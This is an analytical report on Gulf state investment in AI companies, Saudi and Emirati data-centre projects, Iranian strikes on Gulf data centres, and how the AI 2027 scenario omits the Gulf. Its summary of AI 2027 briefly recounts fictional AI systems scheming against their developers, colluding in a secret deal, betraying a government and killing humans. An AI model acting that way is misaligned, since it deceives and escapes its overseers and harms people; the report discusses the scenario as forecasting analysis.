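Few of these lines contain a confirmed payment by a Gulf state investor, so a comparison with worldwide spending has to use a generous estimate. MGX plans to invest around $10 billion a year. AI companies had raised $416.6 billion in 2026 by the time MGX closed its fund, according to figures from the data company Dealroom cited by NDTV. Even if MGX put a whole year's spending into AI companies, it would provide 2.4% of that part-year total. The same $10 billion would have been just under 5% of the 2025 total, which was a little over half as large.

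Dealroom's total can't be added to the $650 billion that the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026, because the same dollar can appear in both, for instance when Amazon invests in OpenAI and OpenAI pays Amazon for computing. On either measure, the Gulf states are significant minority investors in the American AI boom rather than its main source of money. In Anthropic's case, they are roughly on a par with Singapore.

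Gulf investors' money could still matter more than 2% suggests if a company couldn't replace it. Anthropic had little trouble finding other money in 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calculates from the company's prospectus that it had raised $141 billion by 30 June and still had $131 billion. On the estimate above, MGX contributed about a twentieth of the money raised. But thezvi also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for compute, so Anthropic may need far more outside capital if its revenue disappoints. Investors who can provide another large sum would then have more leverage than they have now.

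### How Humain pays for its plans

PIF controlled Humain alone until the state oil company, Aramco, bought a stake. PIF and Aramco announced a non-binding term sheet on 28 October 2025, and the deal closed on 1 November 2026. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* reports that Aramco received 49% while PIF kept 51%. In return, Aramco provided about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, plus AI, computing and digital assets.

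If $2.6 billion bought 49% of Humain, the whole company would be worth a little over $5 billion, or more with Aramco's other contributions included. With 51%, PIF should be able to win ordinary shareholder votes alone. Aramco also plans to use Humain's services in its oil and gas operations. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) argues that the deal gives Humain both money and a customer.

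In January 2026 Humain and Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund also announced a non-binding framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW of data centres. Arab News reports that they later signed two loans totalling up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million). One, of up to 1.1 billion riyals, will help buy GPUs that draw about 25 MW. The other, of up to 1.4 billion riyals, will pay for substations, transmission and grid connections that could eventually serve up to 1 GW of computing equipment.

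Together, Aramco's cash and the loans come to about $3.3 billion. Humain aims for 3 GW by 2030, which would cost $30–60 billion at Alexander's estimate of $10–20 billion per gigawatt, so the new money covers between 5% and 11% of it. Humain has agreed to pay Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company, 8.8 billion riyals to build a 250 MW data centre, which is nearly as much as Aramco's entire cash contribution. Partners will own some of the sites, so Humain won't have to pay for everything, but most of the money still has to come from other sources.

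Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to find customers first. Once a customer signs a long contract, a bank can lend against the promised payments, and outside investors can buy a share of the profits left after the loan is repaid. The more reliable the customer, the more the bank will lend, and the less PIF and Aramco need to put in. A preliminary agreement helps only a little, since the bank can't rely on payments from a customer who can still withdraw. Humain also wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion for a domestic data-centre fund, which still needs regulatory approval, according to EnterpriseAM. It plans a separate fund for GPUs and other equipment.

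Nearly all the money Humain secured in these 2026 deals came from Saudi state institutions, although Amin's stated aim is to rely less on shareholders. Even Saudi Arabia may be unable to finance a build-out of this size alongside its other commitments. Or it may be able to, but want private investors to share the losses if demand falls short. Esmail Al-Sallom, the infrastructure fund's chief executive, says that commercial viability guides its lending, which fits the second explanation slightly better. Either way, the state's wealth doesn't guarantee that Humain will reach 3 GW, because the plan depends on customers the Saudi government doesn't control, and many of the likeliest are American.

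### What a shareholder can influence

Anthropic at first turned Gulf money down. *Anthropic envisage une liste de fonds souverains*, a 2024 Reuters report by Rajesh, cites CNBC's account that the company had privately ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for the 7.84% stake that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. Semafor writes that Anthropic excluded the region's money on national security and moral grounds before it reversed course. The reversal suggests that a growing need for capital can weaken a laboratory's objections to an investor, but it doesn't show that the investor then influences how the laboratory behaves.

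Anthropic's share structure gives outside investors little control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together have only 49.9% of the votes on general matters. The seven founders control the other 50.1% through one special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees, holds another special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. An investor with 2% of the Class A shares would have about 1% of the general votes and no say over the directors the trust chooses.

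According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company's prospectus warns investors that the structure will limit their influence, and that the founders' and the trust's interests may differ from theirs. Issuing more shares won't dilute the founders' votes. Their special share does eventually expire, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. Gulf investors could gain some voting weight after that, but they would still be a small minority.

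Anthropic's public positions are another, weaker test of Gulf investors' influence. In 2025, the year QIA invested, Anthropic defended strict chip export rules that Nvidia and Microsoft opposed. Similar rules had restricted sales to the Gulf. A laboratory whose priority was pleasing Gulf shareholders would probably have kept quiet, although one example can't rule out private pressure on other questions.

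Much less is public about OpenAI and xAI. Both were private when MGX invested, and private companies don't have to publish the rights that come with a funding round. Large investors sometimes negotiate access to financial information, a non-voting seat at board meetings, or the right to keep their ownership percentage by buying into later rounds. It is unknown whether MGX has any of these rights in OpenAI. In a 2025 statement to CNBC, MGX described itself as "a core partner to OpenAI", which doesn't specify what rights it has.

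MGX's connections probably give it more influence than its votes do. G42's Peng Xiao also attends MGX's board meetings, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026), and the Abu Dhabi government is an OpenAI customer. When OpenAI negotiates with G42 over Stargate UAE, it is dealing with people who also invest in OpenAI and may decide whether to invest again. An investor with the same number of shares but no data centres, power or government contracts to offer would have much less leverage.

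## How much Gulf compute exists, and what the 2026 war did to it

By December 2026 the Gulf's AI companies had chip approvals, state money and targets measured in gigawatts, but they had shown very little AI compute in operation. A data-centre project normally goes through four stages: a company announces it, officials license the chips, builders put up the site, and customers start using the computers. Some stages can overlap, as when developers order chips before the building is ready. The biggest figures in the press usually come from announcements, but a project provides no compute until the last stage.

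### Is Stargate UAE running?

In *Introducing Stargate UAE* (May 2025), OpenAI said it expected the first 200 MW of the 1 GW cluster to go live in 2026. That December, Mubadala head Khaldoon Al Mubarak promised it for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 people were then working on the site.

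Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* reports that by February 2026 the contractor had put up the structures and was well into the mechanical and electrical work. In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first advanced AI chips had reached the country. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that he expected the 200 MW "very soon".

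Khazna, the G42 company that develops the campus, had enclosed two 100 MW buildings by August and was installing equipment inside them. Its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, describes the work in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) and says the war caused no delivery delays because Khazna had already moved hundreds of pieces of equipment to the site. In September, Khazna told Bloomberg that it would deliver the 200 MW in the fourth quarter (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). That is a few months later than Al Mubarak had promised, a short delay for construction during a war.

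The best outside check comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction, with 0 MW running. Epoch projected that both buildings would be operating on 1 December, but its latest satellite image dates from November 2025. It based the date on a similar Khazna building in Ajman, another of the seven emirates, which Khazna expected to finish in December 2026. The campus buildings had looked three to six months behind the Ajman building but were being built faster. The comparison is reasonable, though the Ajman building was more than a year late.

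OpenAI's models already run on chips in the UAE. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes a pilot in which Abu Dhabi officials use them to check food-import applications against government rules. The computing takes place in Emirati data centres, but Khazna alone has 30 of those and such a pilot needs few chips, so it is almost no evidence about Stargate UAE.

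Neither OpenAI nor its Emirati partners appear to have announced by late November that the first 200 MW was running, so the safest classification for early December is "under construction and nearly finished". Khazna delivers buildings with power and cooling, so even if it hands them over on time, the customer may still have to install and test servers before OpenAI can use them.

### The rest of the campus

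In its November 2025 image, Epoch saw no clear sign of work on more than those two buildings. Its median date for the full 1 GW is January 2028. In its optimistic scenario, eight more 100 MW buildings would have started together in December 2025 and taken a year and a half each, like the first two. Epoch thinks builders would more realistically stagger the starts over several months. Epoch doesn't mention the war when explaining the date, so January 2028 may be too early.

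The other 4 GW of the campus was still only planned in October 2026, according to Zanon in The National. Al Otaiba had told an audience in May that the 5 GW campus was "now under construction". Building had begun, but the known work covered 200 MW, or 4% of the total.

### Humain's targets and Humain's chips

Humain's targets are as large as the campus's and further from completion. EnterpriseAM reports targets of 1.7 GW as early as 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. In August 2025 the 2030 target was 1.9 GW, according to a summary by Informa Connect, a conference organiser. The summary also lists two sites of about 100 MW each, in Riyadh and Dammam, that Humain planned to open in the second quarter of 2026. Whether they opened on time is unclear.

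The firmest recent figures come from an October 2026 plan with Nvidia for up to 84 MW and about 27,000 chips. Humain wants to start installing the first 14 MW, about 6,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in the fourth quarter of 2026 for its own cloud service. The remaining 70 MW would use about 21,000 chips from the next generation, Vera Rubin, starting in mid-2027. The National reports that this second phase still depends on final agreements. The whole plan equals 2.8% of the 2030 target and 1.4% of the 2034 target, and the part due to start in 2026 is less than 0.5% of the 2030 target.

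Humain may also need another American approval to finish it. The US government has cleared the company for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, and the first 6,000 chips would use up roughly 6,000 of those. If the Commerce Department counts one Rubin chip as more than about 1.4 GB300s, which seems likely for a newer generation, the other 21,000 chips will take Humain over its limit.

Humain's largest known building site is in Oxagon, an industrial zone in Neom, the new city that Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea. Humain's partner there is DataVolt, a data-centre developer that will own and operate the campus. Builders are working on 100 MW of a 360 MW first phase. Operations are due to start in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. With this site opening so late in the year, Humain will struggle to have 1.7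 GW running in 2027 unless it has much more under way elsewhere or counts power connections without computers as "capacity".

### Cloud regions

The Gulf had a data-centre industry before the AI projects. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies run cloud regions there, which are groups of data centres in one area. Customers rent computing from them for websites, databases and everyday software as well as AI. The operators seldom publish how much power these regions use, so the best figures come from the companies that lease them data-centre space.

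Khazna had about 300 MW running in the UAE in August 2026 and almost 370 MW more under construction or in final testing. Jasmin expected nearly 700 MW to be live within 12 to 14 months, all of it already leased. The 370 MW probably includes Stargate UAE's 200 MW and the 100 MW in Ajman, so adding those projects to Khazna's total would probably count them twice. Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* lists Microsoft as Ajman's anchor tenant.

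Other counts of the Emirati market are a little higher because they include Khazna's competitors. Informa Connect cites a January 2026 market report that puts capacity for rent at more than 400 MW. Baxtel's directory *United Arab Emirates (UAE) Data Center Market* lists 52 facilities and 572 MW, some of which may not be running yet. Zanon, citing the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, writes that Emirati data centres consumed about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is an average draw of roughly 340 MW including cooling, which fits an installed capacity of a few hundred megawatts.

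Most of this capacity is for ordinary computing. Capacity's *Khazna expands data centre presence in the UAE* (2025) described the Ajman project as on course to become the region's first data centre optimised for AI, and the project was still unfinished in November 2026.

| Project | Announced | Licensed | Under construction | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW; OpenAI, May 2025 | G42: up to 35,000 GB300s (about 70 MW); Commerce Department, November 2025. Exempt since July 2026, with no set quantity | 200 MW; Khaleej Times, August 2026 | 0 MW; Epoch AI, 18 November 2026 |
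| Rest of the 5 GW campus | 4 GW; Commerce Department, May 2025 | Same exemption for G42 and the named American companies | None confirmed; The National, October 2026 | None |
| Humain | 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034; EnterpriseAM, October 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s (about 70 MW); Commerce Department, November 2025 | 100 MW at Oxagon; Arab News, October 2026 | No published total |
| Microsoft in the UAE | 200 MW more by the end of 2026; Informa Connect, 2026 | Exempt since July 2026 | 100 MW in Ajman, due December 2026; Blackridge Research | No published total |
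| Amazon in the UAE and Bahrain | No published figure | Exempt in the UAE since July 2026 | No published figure | Running with disruption; The Straits Times, September 2026 |
| Cloud regions in Saudi Arabia | Amazon: up to 50 MW by 2028; Fattah and colleagues, September 2026 | No published figure | Microsoft: region due to open in November 2026; Fattah and colleagues | No published total |

Qatar has no row because its approval for 300,000 chips came only in late 2026. If the chips draw about as much power as GB300s, they will need around 600 MW.

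### How the Gulf compares with American sites

Stargate UAE's first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would be 16% or 19% of the size of the largest American site, depending on which Epoch AI figure is right. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic first, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene at 824 MW. Another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which would make it the largest.

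The gap in chips is similar. Epoch expects the first 200 MW to provide about 253,000 H100-equivalents. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026.

The UAE compares more favorably with China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi, full of Nvidia chips, would therefore probably outperform the Horinger site.

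There is no good published total for the world's AI compute, but comparing the Gulf with the United States puts an upper limit on its share. The AI Futures Project puts US AI compute at around 15 GW at the start of 2026. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would equal 1.3% of that. Its share of the world total must be smaller, since other countries have AI compute too and American capacity grew during the year. Even if Khazna used its entire 670 MW, including unfinished capacity, for AI, that would equal only 4.5% of the US figure for January.

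The Gulf is already a hub in some ways. The UAE is the leading place in the region to rent data-centre space, Abu Dhabi's funds own parts of the leading American AI laboratories, and American cloud companies serve customers from Gulf sites. But training or running advanced AI there on a large scale is still a plan, with one big building project nearing completion. Emirati officials sometimes describe becoming a hub as a goal. In Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), the government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, says the country "aims to be" the world's most trusted digital hub.

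### Electricity, water and grid connections

The UAE can probably power Stargate UAE, but the full campus would need a large expansion of the country's electricity system. Zanon calculates that 5 GW running all year would add a quarter to national electricity consumption, not counting cooling. If the 5 GW covers only computing equipment, and a new site needs 1.3 watts in total for every watt of computing (well below the Gulf average of 1.8), the campus would add about a third.

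Annual totals also don't show peak demand, which in the Gulf comes in summer because of air conditioning. A data centre draws nearly constant power all year, and its cooling systems work hardest on the same hot days. The utility has to build enough plants to meet the highest demand on an August evening, after solar output has stopped, even if it has plenty of spare capacity in January.

Two projects address this. The Emirati renewable energy company Masdar and the state utility EWEC are building 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, enough to supply 1 GW for 19 hours without sun. The $6.1 billion project is meant to deliver 1 GW day and night from 2027. EWEC is also building a 1 GW gas-fired plant specifically for data centres with Taqa, another state-backed company. At the 1.3 ratio, Stargate UAE would need 1.3 GW when complete, which the two plants could cover if EWEC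 reserved their output for it. The whole campus would need 6.5 GW, more than three times what the two plants would provide.

Cooling water looks like a smaller problem. Khazna planned adiabatic cooling for its new sites in Abu Dhabi and Ajman, which saves electricity by evaporating water into the air to chill it. Epoch lists Stargate UAE's cooling method as unknown. Removing one megawatt of heat by evaporation takes about 36 cubic metres of water a day, so if the first 200 MW relied on evaporation alone, it would use around 7,000 cubic metres a day, nearly three Olympic swimming pools. The Gulf gets most of its drinking water by desalinating seawater, which takes 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre in an efficient modern plant. Producing the site's water would then add only about half a percent to its electricity use. Supplying it would still require building pipes and desalination capacity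 and, since the war, defending them.

Grid connections can delay a site that has both chips and a power station. The Saudi infrastructure fund's loans to Humain pay for far more grid capacity than the chips will need. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets this as a bet that connections will become scarcer than chips. A simpler explanation may be that a careful lender would pay for the grid first and the chips as late as possible, because substations take years to build and last for decades, while chips lose value within a few years.

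Another drawback for foreign companies is that the UAE doesn't allow corporate power purchase agreements, in which a company buys electricity directly from a producer such as a solar farm. American cloud companies use these agreements to meet their clean-energy promises, and Zanon thinks rival locations may offer them before the UAE does.

### Attacks on data centres

Iran hit data centres in the Gulf at least twice in 2026. In March, drones damaged two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon reported direct hits on both Emirati sites, with structural damage and disrupted power. In July, Iran claimed missile strikes on Amazon data centres in Bahrain, and satellite images later showed damage to two of them. A spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy", which indicates that the strikes on the data centres were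 deliberate.

Amazon's regional service was still disrupted in September, six months after the first attack. Cloud companies protect against failures by copying customers' data and software across several buildings some distance apart. That works well for a fire or a power cut, which normally affects one building, but an enemy can hit several in the same week.

Khazna's data centres were undamaged, and Jasmin says all of them stayed in operation. One possible explanation is that Iran was aiming at American companies. If so, hosting them makes a site more dangerous, and Stargate UAE would be an obvious target. Iran's armed forces have named it as a target. In April they published a video with a map of its location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was right, although the location had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra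 Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

The threat continued into the autumn. The National reports an attack on Riyadh's airport on 10 October, during a lull in the war. The same month, Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that data centres and AI facilities across the region could become targets if the war resumed. Baxtel has removed the addresses of Gulf data centres from its public directory. Removing them may hinder a small armed group, but a government with satellites can find a campus several kilometres across.

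### Spreading out the campus

The revised plan would add defences as well as replace the single campus with several sites, according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times carried in September. Emirati officials began the review soon after the first attacks. Reuters' sources said the officials are considering underground buildings, and sites inside the mountains of the northern emirates for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The new design also includes interceptors against drones and missiles, and equipment to jam their signals. Blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling are also likely. Reuters couldn't establish how close the officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and dates.

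G42's reply that work was progressing as planned is mostly consistent with this. Two of the sources expected the first phase to go ahead at its current site, with added protection, and only the later phases to move. G42 also said it kept the project's details under "continuous review", which allows for a redesign. Reuters' sources are anonymous, but they include an American official and a Western diplomat as well as industry executives, and the change they describe would be expected after the attacks on Amazon.

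Protecting a building is fairly cheap. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, estimates that walls and protection for servers add 5 to 7% to the cost of a data centre. For the $30 billion first phase, that would be $1.5–2.1 billion, not counting air defences or tunnelling.

Spreading out costs more, because every site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. It could also make large training runs less practical, since they work less well when the chips are far apart. Answering users' questions is much easier to split, because separate groups of chips can handle separate requests. The original campus could have both trained a laboratory's largest model and served customers in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, whereas a scattered Emirati network would be better suited to serving customers.

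### Who will use the capacity

Gulf governments can pay for power stations and air defences themselves, but they need customers, mostly foreign ones, to fill the data centres. Khazna seems well placed because it has leased the capacity it is building. OpenAI is the intended user of Stargate UAE, and Epoch thinks G42 will probably own the chips. Local demand is growing too. In November OpenAI signed a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary to bring its models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools.

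OpenAI's commitment beyond the first gigawatt is less certain. Fattah and colleagues report that it has pulled back from other Stargate sites outside the United States and dropped the Stargate name from newer projects. The Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly also stopped using the name. Dropping the name doesn't prove that OpenAI wants less capacity in Abu Dhabi, and the company says it is making good progress there.

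Humain has much more capacity to sell and fewer known buyers. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, and an unnamed American customer would take 50 MW of the Nvidia plan. Together they would use 3.3% of Humain's 2030 target, and neither deal is final. Saudi Compute, an anonymous website, also lists a 500 MW data centre with xAI. That would be five times the size of the other two deals combined, but the site doesn't show how firm the project is.

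The war has made foreign companies more careful without driving them out. Amazon announced its plan for up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia within months of losing buildings in Bahrain and the UAE. Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data-centre operators in the region, says some international investors are carrying on almost as before while others prefer to wait. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, expects the big American cloud companies to hedge by spreading their data centres over more countries. He warns that without long-term commitments from them, the Gulf's largest projects could become expensive buildings with "empty servers".

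## What the scenarios said about the Gulf

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known scenarios of advanced AI, appeared on 3 April 2025, six weeks before the UAE and the United States unveiled their 5 GW campus. It runs from mid-2025 into the 2030s, often month by month. It gives dates, chip counts and shares of the world's compute, so a reader can tell fairly precisely where it leaves a country out.

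The writers started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. They scrapped the result and began again many times, and also explored branches they didn't publish. The Gulf may have come up in some of those branches, but readers can check only the published text.

### How to look for a missing region

The obvious start is a word search. The useful words here are Gulf, Middle East, UAE, Emirates, Abu Dhabi, Saudi, Qatar and sovereign fund. Finding one of them proves little, because a writer can mention a country without giving it anything to do, so it helps to sort the results under three codes:

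- **Absent:** the text never names the country.
- **Mentioned in passing:** the text names the country, but it decides nothing in the story.
- **Actor with choices:** the country's government or companies decide something and could have decided otherwise.

A word search will miss a country that the writers counted without naming, for example under "rest of the world". If the named shares of a total don't add up to 100%, someone unnamed holds the rest. Passages on matters in which the Gulf later played a part, such as where companies build data centres, who pays for them and who may buy chips, also deserve a close reading even where the search finds nothing.

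### The story of AI 2027

The leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional, because the writers didn't want to single out real companies. OpenBrain concentrates on AI systems that speed up its own research. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. A month later Agent-3 writes code better than any human. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it is working against the company. A whistleblower tells the New York Times about this in October.

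A committee of company and government representatives then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own interests, and the American and Chinese AIs reach a private deal in 2029. The AI that results from the deal kills nearly all humans with biological weapons in 2030.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4. The government sells OpenBrain most of the computing capacity of its five closest American competitors, and OpenBrain builds safer models. The United States and China agree to a treaty in July 2028, but China's AI secretly betrays its own government in the negotiations. A coup around 2030 brings elections to China, and other countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

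The writers call their work a forecast as well as a scenario. In a note, the AI Futures Project says the story is roughly the single most likely path, and that the writers' median dates for human-level AI are somewhat later than the story's. According to an appendix, the forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because until then the writers mostly extended existing trends. Most of the Gulf's rise as an AI hub falls in that earlier period.

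### Two mentions of the Middle East

The search finds "Middle East" twice in the main text, endings, notes and appendices. It finds none of the other words.

| Part of *AI 2027* | What the search finds | Code for the Gulf states |
|---|---|---|
| Main text, to October 2027 | Nothing | Absent |
| Notes to the main text | "Middle East" once, as the site of a possible war | Absent by name |
| Race ending and its notes | Nothing | Absent |
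| Slowdown ending and its notes | "Middle East" once, as a region losing influence | Absent by name |
| Appendices | Nothing | Absent |
| Compute supplement, list of chip owners and users | No Gulf entry, only "rest of the world" | Counted without a name |

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI rises from fifth to second place on the administration's list of priorities in February 2027, when officials learn how well Agent-2 can hack. The AI Futures Project explains in a note that first place goes to whatever crisis is under way, perhaps an arms build-up around Taiwan, "a new war in the Middle East" or political upheaval at home. The note gives these as examples of what might distract a president, without dates or probabilities, so it didn't predict the war that began in the region in February 2026. It also doesn't connect any of them with data centres.

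The other mention comes in February 2028, in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues name the region as one of three whose people look on nervously and sense their "growing irrelevance". They make this judgement in half a sentence, without an argument. It is plausible for that point in the scenario, when one American project has half of the world's AI compute and models that beat top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. It is much less informative about 2025 to 2027, when companies were still short of power, sites and capital.

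AI 2027 also mentions oil wealth once, as a comparison. In its slowdown ending, people begin to see in 2029 that within a few years almost all government revenue will come from taxing or nationalising the AI companies, a prospect the scenario compares to "an impoverished country sitting atop giant oil fields". The comparison is about America's future, and the scenario doesn't cover what the existing oil states would do with their money.

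### How the story treats other countries

The Gulf is not the only region with little to do. The table applies the same codes to everyone else.

| Country or region | Its part in the story | Code |
|---|---|---|
| China | Merges its AI research, steals Agent-2, seeks a treaty | Actor with choices |
| Russia | Tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, later hints at "strategic countermeasures" | Actor with choices, without effect |
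| European governments | Demand a pause, and some later call for an independent AI effort | Actors with choices, without effect |
| United Kingdom | Receives no early access to OpenBrain's best models, then a limited look at one | Mentioned in passing |
| Taiwan | Makes most American AI chips, while China considers an invasion | Mentioned in passing |
| India and Israel | Join the European summits that demand a pause | Mentioned in passing |
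| Middle East, Africa and South America | Watch uneasily | Mentioned in passing |
| Gulf states | None | Absent |

The American government and OpenBrain make most of the decisions, and China makes nearly all the others. Russia's attempt at theft fails because Russia waited too long and placed its spies badly. OpenBrain had agreed to show new models to the UK government's AI testing institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British government learns nothing about the models OpenBrain keeps for itself.

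Taiwan is the closest parallel to a Gulf state that hosts computing, because it is a third place with something that one or both powers need. In August 2027, TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, and Chinese hawks urge their government to act against the island. Taiwan's government makes no decisions in the scenario. If the scenario had put American data centres in Abu Dhabi, it might have treated the UAE similarly, as a place the powers fight over.

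So the two-power framing partly explains the Gulf's absence. But the Gulf is left out more completely than Europe. European governments are at least shown objecting. The writers also explain why the UK is uninformed, but not why the leading American company doesn't use Gulf money or sites.

### Sites, money, chips and attacks

AI 2027 places OpenBrain's computing in the United States. In late 2025 the company uses a network of campuses "sprawled across the country", linked by fibre-optic cable worth billions of dollars. The network has the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s and draws 2 GW, and construction to at least double it is under way. The real companies that OpenBrain stands for also build mainly in the United States, so the choice was a good approximation. However, it ruled out a foreign campus, and OpenAI announced one in Abu Dhabi a month and a half after the scenario was published.

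China's computing also has a known location, a secure zone that the government builds at the Tianwan nuclear power station. By August 2027 the zone holds the equivalent of 5 million H100s and draws 4 GW. AI 2027 clearly treats the location of chips as a security issue, but it discusses this for China and for OpenBrain's cables, and hardly at all for the rest of the world's chips.

In *AI 2027*, the money for AI is American. OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on its data centres by late 2025, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon lead worldwide spending of $400 billion a year. In 2028 Wall Street pays for the new robot factories. No foreign government or state fund buys a share of OpenBrain, although Abu Dhabi's MGX had invested in OpenAI six months before the scenario appeared.

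The slowdown ending does give a reason to leave shareholders out. By 2029 anyone with the right AI investments, presumably including a fund like MGX, is pulling ahead of the rest of society, but even the richest investor ranks below the few people who control the AIs. Anthropic's share structure, which gives outside investors little control, is some evidence for the view that a stake in a laboratory makes its owner rich but not powerful. That evidence doesn't cover an investor that also owns the building where the AI runs.

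Chip exports matter a great deal in the story, but only as a way to hold China back. Washington tightens the controls in August 2027 and again that December, when it also requires every chip to report its location. It never grants an export licence in return for investment, and no buyer outside China asks for one.

The scenario's forecasts for China itself were fairly accurate. It expected China to have about a million legally imported chips by mid-2026, and Commerce Department records show licences for about 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since a licence is not a delivery and the records include more capable chips than the scenario assumed. The scenario also expected smugglers to bring in about 60,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which it put at roughly 15% of China's total computing capacity. It included no legal flow of chips to the Gulf on that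 scale, but Washington approved the equivalent of 70,000 GB300s for G42 and Humain in November 2025.

In the story, the White House also asks the Pentagon in August 2027 to plan strikes on Chinese data centres, in case America's lead comes under threat. A note to the race ending imagines drones small enough for spies to smuggle in and launch in swarms at data centres and military bases. In reality, Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in March 2026. The writers foresaw that data centres would become military targets but expected the United States and China to be the attackers. They didn't consider that a regional power might hit American data centres in a third country during a war that wasn't about AI.

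### The unnamed fifth of the world's compute

In August 2027 American companies together have 70% of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. That leaves 20%, twice China's share, and the writers don't identify who has it. (A separate 20% in the slowdown ending is American. It is the part of the 70% that the government can't merge into OpenBrain, because it sits in small clusters, serves critical uses or is too hard to secure.)

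*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, helps explain the remainder. It estimates the number of AI chips in the world and divides them by owner and, separately, by end user, who may rent the chips. It puts all countries other than the United States and China into one category, "rest of the world".

| | Owned, end of 2024 | Owned, end of 2027 | Used, end of 2024 | Used, August 2027 |
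|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 82% | 87% | 66% | 70% |
| China | 9% | 8% | 14% | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 9% | 5% | About 20% | 20% |

The last column comes from the story and the others from Dean. The American shares for 2024 and the final 20% are what remains after subtracting the others. The two ownership figures for China cover only its four largest technology companies, so the country's real share is higher.

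The story's shares appear to count use rather than ownership. According to a note, OpenBrain gets its 20% in collaboration with a large cloud company, and Dean expects the leading AI company to use 15–20% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 while owning only about 6%. The unnamed 20% also matches Dean's estimate of the share that users in the rest of the world had in 2024, so it probably belongs to ordinary companies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere that rent most of their computing from American cloud companies. This partly excuses the writers for ignoring it, because scattered customers running everyday software couldn't easily combine their share to compete with OpenBrain.

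Most of the chips behind that 20% may be in the United States or China. Dean expects AI to draw about 60 GW worldwide at the end of 2027, with 50 GW in the United States and 10 GW everywhere else, including China. The Tianwan zone draws 4 GW with 60% of China's compute, so all of China would need about 6.7 GW if its other chips draw power at the same rate. That leaves about 3.3 GW for all other countries. A fifth of the world's chips would need around 12 GW at the average rate, so nearly three quarters of them would have to be in the United States or China. This estimate is rough because it mixes figures for August and December.

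The forecast also left little room for a Gulf hub. Stargate UAE would take up almost a third of the 3.3 GW when complete, and the full 5 GW campus would exceed it by half. The same 3.3 GW would also have to cover Europe, Japan, India and Malaysia. The forecast may still prove right, because Epoch AI's median date for the completed Stargate UAE is January 2028, a month after Dean's forecast ends, and the site had 0 MW running in November 2026. The first 200 MW would use about 6% of the 3.3 GW.

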